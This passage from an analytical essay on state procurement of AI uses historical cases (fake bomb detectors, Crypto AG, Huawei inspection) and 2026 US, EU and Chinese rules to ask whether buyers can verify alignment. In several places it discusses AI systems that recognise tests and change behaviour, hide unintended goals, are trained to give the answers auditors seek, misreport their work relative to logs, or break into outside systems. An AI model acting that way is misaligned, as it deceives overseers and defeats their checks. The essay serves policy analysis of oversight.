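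Bribery explains much of this. Tufts University's *International arms trade* cites an American inspector general's estimate that 75 per cent of McCormick's revenue went on bribes. At that rate, officials would have received $7,500 from the sale of a $10,000 device, while the device itself cost less than $50. An Iraqi court convicted a general, Jihad al-Jabiri, of taking McCormick's money. A bribed official gains from the purchase whether or not the device works, so he has a strong reason to prevent a test. Once people had died, even an honest official would have had to answer for the mistake if he admitted it.

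Models of credence goods treat the state as a single buyer who wants to know the truth. In Iraq, the people who chose the equipment did not stand at the checkpoints, and they became more defensive when it was proved worthless. A ministry whose leaders have staked their careers on an AI system might react to a bad audit in the same way, even if no one had been bribed.

The courts punished some of the sellers. McCormick, who admitted to sales of more than $50 million, had to forfeit £8 million. A Thai court sentenced an executive of Avia Satcom to nine years in prison, his third conviction over the GT200. But another Thai court cleared a company that had sold eight devices for 10.4 million baht, because there was too little evidence that its executives knew the devices were faulty, according to Nation Thailand's *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors*. An AI laboratory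 that sold a misaligned system could often truthfully say that it didn't know of the fault. A state that wanted compensation would need a contract that made the seller pay regardless of what it knew.

### Cipher machines that served another principal

Governments that bought Crypto AG's cipher machines could not have learned from daily use that American and West German spies could read their messages. When a foreign ministry typed in a message, its embassy received it intact, and most people who intercepted it could not read it.

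*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation with German and Swiss broadcasters, made the story public. It drew mainly on an internal CIA history and an oral history compiled by the BND, the German foreign intelligence service. From 1970, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, controlled almost everything the Swiss company did, in partnership with the BND. They chose its staff, directed its sales and weakened its algorithms so that they could easily break the codes. Customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American military governments and the Vatican.

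The machines followed their buyers' instructions but also secretly served another principal, so they worked well without being aligned with the buyers' goals. American spies used them to follow Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis of 1979 and to pass information about Argentina's forces to Britain during the Falklands War. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

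Crypto's owners earned money from sales and intelligence from the flaw. Because each sale is worth more to such a seller, it can afford to undercut an honest rival or spend more on marketing. Crypto's sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, according to The News' *The intelligence coup of the century*, which reprints part of the investigation. In the lemons argument, bad sellers stay in the market because their goods cost them less. Crypto's owners also wanted the flawed machines in as many embassies as possible.

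Clients had warnings. Documents released in the 1970s showed that the company's founder had corresponded extensively with a leading NSA figure. Careless public remarks by American officials, including President Ronald Reagan, tipped off some targets. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, and the CIA's history describes the resulting publicity as devastating. The BND decided the risk of exposure was too great and left in the early 1990s. The CIA bought its share and carried on until 2018, when it sold the company's assets.

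Clients had reasons to keep buying despite these warnings. None of the warnings proved that the machines were rigged, and even a rigged machine was worth having. India and Pakistan were both customers, and each could hide its messages from the other as long as the other could not break the code. Suppose a state valued a secure machine at 100, a rigged one at 60 and the best alternative at 50. It would buy from Crypto even if it were certain that the Americans were listening. At a 30 per cent chance of rigging, the machine would be worth 88 to the state. A test proving it secure would raise the price the state was willing to pay but would not change its choice of supplier.

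Miller attributes the company's decline to the spread of online encryption, which made strong codes available to everybody. More than a dozen countries were still using its machines when the story broke in 2020. States may likewise keep using an AI system they suspect, because it is still better than their neighbours' systems, until a trustworthy one is nearly as capable.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto because they were suspicious of its links to the West. Judging the seller is a crude test, but it kept them from buying machines with a weakness that testing might well have missed. American spies still learned a great deal from other countries' messages about dealings with Moscow and Beijing. Similarly, a government that refuses to use a suspect AI system may still be exposed through allies and contractors who use it.

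It is unclear how many clients could have found the flaw themselves. They would have needed experts able to analyse an algorithm that the world's best-funded code-breakers had helped to weaken, and a state with such experts could have designed its own machines. Talking to the company's staff would not have helped much either. The salesman Iran arrested did not know the equipment was rigged, so he could have defended it sincerely.

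The arrangement became public because the spies wrote an account of it and somebody leaked it. The Swiss government then opened an investigation and revoked the export licence of a company that had taken over Crypto's brand and international business. Miller's documents indicate that Swiss officials must have known about the arrangement for decades, but they acted only after learning that journalists were about to publish.

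### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese company, is one of the largest makers of telephone network equipment. By 2010 it was supplying parts of Britain's critical infrastructure, and the government worried about the risks. British operators, not the state, bought the equipment, so the government acted more like a regulator than a customer.

Huawei and the UK government agreed to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget, so in effect it paid for the inspection of its own products. The government still tried to keep the inspectors independent. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the appointment of senior staff and had the final say over what the centre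 tested. From 2014, an oversight board chaired by GCHQ supervised the work, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

The government also paid for a yearly audit of the centre's independence. Ernst & Young found no major concerns, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The audit covered matters such as budgets and hiring, but not the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed separately.

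Inspectors had far better access than most buyers of AI can expect. They had Huawei's source code and could build copies of the operators' networks. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, and that year it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the operators.

Even so, the inspectors could not confirm that they were examining the right product. Huawei's build process, which turned source code into the binaries that the equipment runs, was too disorderly for anyone to be confident that the code in Banbury had produced the binaries in British networks. In 2010 the NCSC's predecessor had asked the company to bring the process under proper control, but the problem remained eight years later.

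A state that holds an AI model's weights can do the equivalent check more easily, by comparing the two files number by number. A customer who reaches the model only over the internet has to trust that the supplier is answering its questions with the same model the customer tested.

The inspectors also found code that looked safer than it was. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe versions of certain functions, which prevent a program from writing more data into memory than there is room for. In one product, some code gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, so anyone searching the source code for the approved names would have found them. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. An AI developer would be doing much the same thing if it trained a system to produce the answers an auditor looks for.

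The board lowered its assurance as the inspectors learned more. Its *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". From 2018 the board gave only limited assurance, and in 2019 it reported no material progress. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board said this was only an initial budget for activities the company had not yet specified. The board's *Annual Report 2021* noted sustained progress on individual faults but no overall improvement in quality.

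According to Huawei's *Guo Ping Responds to the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019), the company's chairman said the report confirmed the absence of "backdoors", or deliberate secret ways in. The report had made the weaker claim that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects found. In code with hundreds of mistakes, an inspector would struggle to tell a deliberate flaw from an accidental one. In eight years of privileged access, the government had learned much more about Huawei's competence than about anybody's intentions.

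### Why Britain removed the equipment

The board had no power over what operators bought. In January 2020 the NCSC advised them to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to limit it to 35 per cent of the rest of their new 5G and fibre networks (NCSC, 2020). It did so partly because of Huawei's poor engineering, citing the board's findings. It also wrote that the telecoms supply chain did not reward good security, much like the complaint that buyers do not pay for alignment.

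On 15 May, the United States tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer have its own chip designs manufactured with American technology. On 14 July, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Britain banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

The timing suggests that the new sanctions prompted the ban, which came 60 days after them. Two years of bad inspection reports had led only to a cap. In late 2019 the NCSC still thought it could manage the effects of an earlier, milder set of sanctions.

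The inspection mattered less directly. In its July analysis, the NCSC explained that the sanctions stopped Huawei from sending affected products and designs to the centre, so the inspection could not work. The government moved the centre into a separate company, hoping to solve this. The larger problem was that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips or build new tools without American technology. The inspectors had never seen such tools, and the NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in equipment made with them. Years of inspection had also given the NCSC a low opinion of Huawei's engineering, so it doubted the company could manage a redesign safely.

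So the state tolerated equipment it knew was flawed while it could examine the flaws, and turned against it when it expected to lose that ability. In 2019 the board had said that even limited assurance was possible only because the defects were fairly well understood. If governments treated AI this way, a laboratory that stopped giving inspectors access would lose business even if its system was no worse than before.

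This reading calls for caution, because the NCSC's papers are the government's own account of its decision, and a technical paper would not record diplomatic pressure from Washington. The papers also explain the ban on new equipment better than the order to remove the old. The NCSC would have continued to cover existing 5G equipment under its safeguards, and it argued that quickly removing Huawei from all networks would be riskier than keeping it. It also worried about supplies, because it expected the United States to keep tightening the sanctions until they worked.

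Britain also made an exception where it had few alternatives. Nokia was the only other established supplier of equipment for fixed fibre networks, so the NCSC continued to accept Huawei's fibre equipment for a transitional period. The agency admitted that it might never gain enough assurance in these products, and that it would have recommended excluding them in almost any other circumstance. Even a well-informed state choosing between two or three leading AI laboratories could likewise end up buying a product it distrusts.

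### Unchecked or uncheckable

| | Bomb detectors | Cipher machines | Huawei equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ordinary use revealed | Little, because bombs were rare | Nothing about who else could read the messages | Some faults, but not whether anyone intended them |
| What a useful check required | About 20 blind trials | Expert analysis of the algorithm | Years of work by cleared staff with the source code |
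| How the truth came out | Blind tests and a criminal trial | Leaked histories by the spy agencies | Published inspection reports |
| Effect on purchases | Thailand stopped buying but went on using them | No collapse until better alternatives spread | A cap, then a ban after American sanctions |

The buyers of bomb detectors failed to check them. Most buyers of the cipher machines probably lacked the expertise to check them, though some states had it. Only Huawei's equipment had a part of its quality that even a capable government with unusual access could not check, because no inspection of the code could establish what the company might do under orders from Beijing or what its next product would be like.

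Britain did the most checking in the hardest case, which counts against the idea that states ignore what they cannot see. But Britain was looking for interference by a foreign rival, and the Soviet Union and China were also guarding against a rival when they refused Crypto's machines. A security service trained to look for enemies may take less interest in a misaligned AI system built at home by a friendly company, because no enemy is behind it. States might therefore pay well for assurance about foreign AI and too little for assurance about their own.

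These three cases cannot show how often this happens. They are famous because something went wrong, and a government that tests a device and rejects it because it doesn't work rarely makes the news. The Intercept's *This Fake Bomb Detector Is Blamed for Hundreds of Deaths* (2015) reports that Dan Kaszeta, a former US Secret Service security specialist, began tracking the fake detectors after a seller approached him in 2006, when he worked for the US government. Nobody has counted how many officials recognized such offers as fraudulent. Some details of the three cases are also uncertain, because the figure for Iraqi bribes is an estimate and the CIA's account of Crypto comes from an agency describing its own success.

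These cases also differ from AI in two ways. None of the equipment could recognise a test and change its behaviour, as an AI system might, so Thailand could take the results of its 20 trials at face value. And in two of the cases somebody knew about the problem. A jury found that McCormick knew his detectors were useless, and the CIA kept a written history of what it had done to the cipher machines. If an AI system acquires an unintended goal in training, even the seller may not know, so there may be no fraud to prosecute and no secret file for a journalist to find.

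## How governments buy and check AI in 2026

Britain inspected Huawei for a decade because it feared what Beijing might ask of the company. The United States buys its most advanced AI from American companies, so its 2026 procurement documents can show what a state asks for when it isn't worried about a foreign supplier.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War), sent his senior staff a strategy that orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth calls military AI a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

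If Hegseth meant the alignment of AI systems, he put in writing that his department would rather have a system with the wrong goals than a late one. But he never defines "alignment", which people in the Pentagon also use for how offices fit together and whether they agree. Elsewhere in the memo, he uses it only in that sense. He describes the strategy as "aligned with" the president's AI plan and wants older policy aligned with his directives. Andrew Mapes, an official in the Pentagon's AI office, used the word similarly in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), when he compared his office's new place in the hierarchy with "our prior alignment".

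Hegseth made a similar argument in a speech at SpaceX the same month. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes him complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and then repeating the line about imperfect alignment almost word for word. This suggests he would rather field a system than wait for every office to sign off on it.

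The evidence for the other reading is that the sentence is about AI, where "alignment" has a well-known technical meaning, and that the memo's next paragraph is about AI models. KJZZ also quotes the two parts of the speech separately, so one may not have directly followed the other. The organisational reading still seems more likely, because the whole paragraph is about speed and ends with an order to measure how fast projects deploy. If that reading is right, Hegseth was not weighing the chance of a misaligned system, and the sentence is poor evidence of what his department would pay to avoid one.

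In the memo, Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that his staff must eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. This will be a "primary procurement criterion", as will "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning. He wants usage and effect on missions to decide which AI projects keep their funding. His criteria do not include evidence that a system pursues the goals its users intend.

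A 30-day deadline leaves time for automated trials but little for skilled auditors, whose slower work the department would have to repeat with every new model.

### Ten projects and three staff

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon follows its own guidelines for responsible AI. It surveyed ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including systems that identify targets automatically and tools that process surveillance. KJZZ describes the respondents as ten officials, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes them as ten parts of the department, each answering for one project.

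| GAO finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Projects whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Projects whose requirements did not follow the responsible-AI guidelines | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know if anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Posts filled in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Planned responsible-AI measures still incomplete, April 2026 | 29 of 64 |

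The six projects with known risks may be the better-run ones, because their teams at least looked for risks. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are more worrying. Monitoring a deployed system does not require a method for detecting hidden goals, and it shows the buyer how well the system is aligned in everyday use.

We can't generalise from the ten projects the GAO selected to all 300. Even if it had drawn them at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also told KJZZ that some of the projects were at an early stage, so they may still get a monitoring plan. But the officials were describing their own projects, so they had little reason to exaggerate the faults.

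The guidelines come from a 2021 memo, which Czyz distinguished from a binding department instruction. The Responsible AI Division, which helps projects apply them, has three staff and about 100 projects per person. With all ten posts filled, it would have about 30 per person. Even at $250,000 each, filling the seven empty posts would cost $1.75 million a year, which is trivial for the Pentagon. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the posts while their office was being restructured.

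The council that brings together the Pentagon's responsible-AI staff did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other work, such as writing guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the GAO that during the gap they had problems that closer collaboration could have eased. The lapse began under President Biden and continued under President Trump, so Hegseth's preference for speed cannot fully explain it. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report.

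Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that "responsible" AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI. Soldiers who don't know a system's limits will use it badly, and they learn those limits through testing and training. If he is right, Hegseth's choice between speed and care is partly false, and neglecting testing makes the military less effective. The argument is strongest for ordinary unreliability and weaker for a system with a hidden goal, which might be very effective until that goal affected its behavior.

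Federal agencies also miss some of what they could learn from using AI, which makes it harder for them to choose better next time. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, found that agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and urged them to collect and apply lessons from their purchases. ExecutiveGov lists the Pentagon among the agencies whose internal policies bar them from collecting such lessons.

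### A quality that the contracts do cover

The Pentagon can be demanding about qualities in AI that its political leaders care about. In 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December the White House budget office turned it into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04, and in October 2026 the Pentagon told its contracting staff how to apply them. The rules require language models to follow two "unbiased AI" principles. Truth-seeking means putting factual accuracy first and admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality means not slanting answers in favour of a political position.

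According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, vendors may have to supply documentation of the model or system, an acceptable use policy, resources for users and a way for them to report bad outputs. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and other controls that affect the model's outputs. The demands extend to subcontractors.

If an output seems to break the principles, the Pentagon sends the vendor a written notice, and the vendor has 15 business days to respond. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so the Pentagon has legal grounds to act against a vendor that fails to correct the problem. Contracting staff can adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase but cannot drop the requirement.

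This procedure suits faults that users can see. Suppose a department's staff make a million requests a year. A fault that appears once in 10,000 requests will produce about 100 bad outputs a year, more than enough for a notice. A hidden goal that affects one output in ten million requests will produce a bad output once every ten years on average, and if that output leads to an attack on a power grid, a reply within three weeks will come too late to prevent the harm.

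The government made compliance with these principles mandatory even though the Pentagon cannot check it very well, so states do not always limit contracts to what they can easily check. Somebody who asks a question because he doesn't know the answer often cannot tell whether the model's response is true, and people with different politics will disagree about which answers are neutral. A vendor could also train a model to be even-handed on the subjects officials are likely to ask about and leave it slanted elsewhere, which would again be only apparent obedience.

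So a state can demand a quality before it has a reliable test for it, provided its leaders want that quality. It helps that neutrality need not delay a model or limit what it can do. The same clauses could cover part of alignment with few changes. For example, a contract could require the vendor to hand over its results from tests for unauthorised actions, and could allow a notice whenever a system's account of its work does not match the logs.

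### Four words in a presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which goes some way towards asking for alignment itself. It requires the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each of those words.

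| Term | Definition in the memorandum, in short | What a buyer would need in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Many trials under those conditions |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use | Trials in situations nobody has planned for |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives | Some way to tell which objectives it is pursuing |
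| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Logs, staff to read them and a working off switch |

The United States does, in effect, ask for aligned AI. It requires systems to be designed for steerability, which is close to the usual meaning of alignment, and for robustness, which extends to untested situations. However, a vendor can sincerely claim to have designed a system this way without knowing whether the design worked.

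Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. He also told agencies to prioritise research on the four qualities and asked for a plan that includes a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the Biden administration had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas Trump's approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. Testing in-house means a state does not have to trust an auditor paid by the seller.

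The penalties fall mainly on companies. As far as the law allows, agencies must end their contracts with any company that has repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it. Agencies can document repeated conduct, but they may see evidence of an AI system's hidden goal only once.

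Trump's strictest demand is that no company or adversary be able to switch off or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the state from a disloyal supplier, as Crypto AG was to the governments that bought its cipher machines. A system with goals nobody intended is a different danger, and the demand could make it worse, because a laboratory that discovered a fault in a deployed model could not withdraw the model on its own authority.

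### Thirty days with a new model

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the government gets 30 days with a new model before the company gives it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. A classified process measures the model's ability to carry out cyber operations to determine whether the order covers it.

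No company has to take part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order expressly disclaims any intention to require licences or clearance. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order depends on existing funding, so it is unclear how the government will pay for the new work.

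An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the cut to 30 days a minor win for the technology industry. The cut gives a rough idea of how much the administration valued evidence. It would not ask companies for two more months, even voluntarily, though any delay would have placed little direct burden on the government.

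In those 30 days, the government mainly learns how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as building human values into a system, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattack. A benchmark of cyber ability can't replace an alignment audit, because how well a model hacks doesn't show whether it has goals nobody intended. The government could still use its access for both kinds of testing if the staff and the companies were willing.

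The government did not publish its framework for reviewing models, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling", as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Secrecy makes sense for test questions, because developers could otherwise train their models to answer them, but it is harder to justify for the rules. Customers who do not know what the government looked for cannot tell what it means that a model passed the review.

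Officials did act forcefully once in that period. In June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before allowing them back. So the United States will delay a leading American product when it believes in the danger and can measure it. But the delay mainly affected Anthropic and its customers, and the danger was that people might misuse the models.

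Some members of Congress want reviews to be compulsory. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set out security testing for frontier models. Compulsory review would cover companies that decline to take part, but reviewers would still need a way to find hidden goals. A law that required models to pass a weak test might also make buyers overconfident.

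### Auditors whom the companies choose

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company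 fixes any problems.

On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed dates, which CNA (2026) took from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for monitoring the alignment of models in critical areas |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for their controls |
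| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will apply. On alignment monitoring, they only have to make an announcement by the end of the year. The December statement also defines the purpose of alignment monitoring narrowly, as ensuring that models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Such access was the visible failure of the summer, and a company can look for it in its logs.

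The accord asks auditors to judge whether controls are "operating as intended", which is easier than judging whether a model is aligned. Suppose a company's monitoring software catches 40 per cent of unauthorised actions. An auditor who confirms that the software ran on every task and that the right team dealt with each alert can truthfully report that the controls operate as intended, even though the software misses the other 60 per cent. Such an audit provides treatment verifiability, which did little to stop undertreatment in the experiments with human traders.

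The government's role is small. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Under the four commitments, the auditors' reports go to the company's board. A ministry that wanted to use them to choose a supplier would have to ask for them in its contract.

Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a large loophole because it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment through audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree a scope that left out the worst risks, and customers could mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications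 for auditors, disclosure of commercial relationships, and reports that state what the auditor did not examine.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter accreditation rules would probably bring it business, but her point about conflicts of interest is sound. However, her remedies resemble the rules that failed to keep audits honest in Gujarat while polluters chose and paid their auditors, and she would still let companies choose and pay theirs. She also warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers, which is a fair objection to any scheme that relies on a few accredited firms.

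### What other states can check

The European Union has the strongest legal power to look inside a model. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or to the source code, and it can fine a developer who refuses. It may use this power when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the law, or to investigate a risk to the whole Union. The Act's preamble mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent".

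The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army would need its own contract to get the access that the Commission has by law. To use that access, the Commission also needs people who know what to look for, and it competes with the laboratories to hire them.

China examines what models say. A February 2024 technical standard for AI services open to the Chinese public required assessors to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. Many of the dangers listed in the standard are political. The standard tests apparent obedience, so a model with any goals could pass by learning which answers the assessors want.

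Despite their very different politics, China and the United States have both made detailed efforts to regulate the opinions AI models express. Those opinions are easy to observe, and they matter to politicians. This fits the idea that states check what they can see, or equally that they check what their leaders find threatening.

Britain has specialists but little formal power. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models only when their developers agree. It publishes some unwelcome results, such as its finding on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on software suppliers, and any government can read them before signing a contract.

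### Reasons not to pay

The American documents do not give the government's total spending on checking AI. The June memorandum provides for a classified annex, and some testing may happen out of public view. Vacant posts, short deadlines and voluntary rules are indirect evidence of low spending. If spending is low, the inability to verify alignment is only one possible reason.

The alignment package from the race models, which costs 50, makes the alternatives easier to compare. Half the packages on offer are fake, and a real one is worth 90 to a state facing a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The states below all reject an untested package, but for different reasons.

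| Why the state declines | Value to it of a package it knows is real | Would a perfect test change its mind? |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot tell real packages from fake ones | 90 | Yes |
| It puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent | 9 | No |
| Its leaders care about only the next 3 of the system's 10 years | 27 | No |
| It counts only the 40 per cent of the harm that falls on its own people | 36 | No |

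The third row assumes that the danger is spread evenly over the ten years. Governments probably have a little of each problem, and together these make testing harder. Suppose a state puts the chance of disaster at 8 per cent and counts 80 per cent of the harm. A real package is then worth about 58 to it, still more than the price. But a passed test would persuade it only if the false-pass rate were at most about 14 per cent, down from 72, so it needs much better evidence than a more worried government would.

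The four explanations predict different conduct. A state held back only by its inability to verify alignment would spend freely on the parts it can check, and on research into checking the rest. The June memorandum partly fits this prediction, since it orders test methods and research on steerability. The GAO's findings do not, because a department that wanted assurance and lacked only a good test would have filled seven inexpensive posts and found out who was going to monitor its systems. Even if the Pentagon's checks missed the worst dangers, officials would still have a reason to run them, since they would also catch ordinary faults that endanger its own soldiers.

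A state that did not believe in the risk would neglect even the cheap checks, and would change its conduct more after accidents than after advances in testing. The accord appeared about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and its wording on hacking closely matches what went wrong. But officials plainly believe that AI can be dangerous, since they put Anthropic's models under export controls in June. They seem more convinced that enemies will misuse AI than that AI will misbehave by itself. This difference in belief is probably the best single explanation of the American record, though it rests on a handful of decisions, and the classified part of the record could contradict it.

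Short horizons are harder to distinguish from disbelief. Hegseth demands monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months, which favours anything that works quickly, and a hidden flaw may not appear until he has left office. If short horizons were the main problem, career officials who expect to stay for decades would ask for more testing than political appointees who had read the same evidence. The department would also buy checks that give results within months, such as monitoring, and underfund long-term research. The vacancies and the uncertainty about monitoring suggest that the Pentagon sometimes neglects even the quick checks.

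If the main problem were that the harm from failures falls on others, a state would test carefully where its own forces might be hurt and less carefully where the victims would be foreigners or private companies. It would also welcome a treaty that made every state take the same precautions. Someone could roughly test this explanation by sorting the GAO's ten projects by who would suffer from a failure and comparing how well their teams followed the guidelines. The accord covers harm to third parties, but it asks the companies to pay for preventing it.

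Another explanation, which Hegseth himself gives, is fear of a rival. It explains the 30-day deadlines well, because delay does more harm in a race. It does not explain the vacancies, since hiring seven advisers would not slow down any project. A government driven by rivalry would spend generously on safety work that ran alongside development, and would accept more delay whenever its lead grew.

The most informative purchase to watch for is a check that already works and takes almost no time, such as comparing a system's reports of its work with its logs. That comparison would have caught some of what kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The Pentagon could require it in its next contracts, using the notice procedure it wrote for biased outputs. If it does, and adds tests for hidden goals as those improve, it probably neglected alignment earlier because it lacked good tests. If it leaves out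 even the comparison with the logs, it is unlikely to buy a better alignment audit until officials take the danger more seriously.
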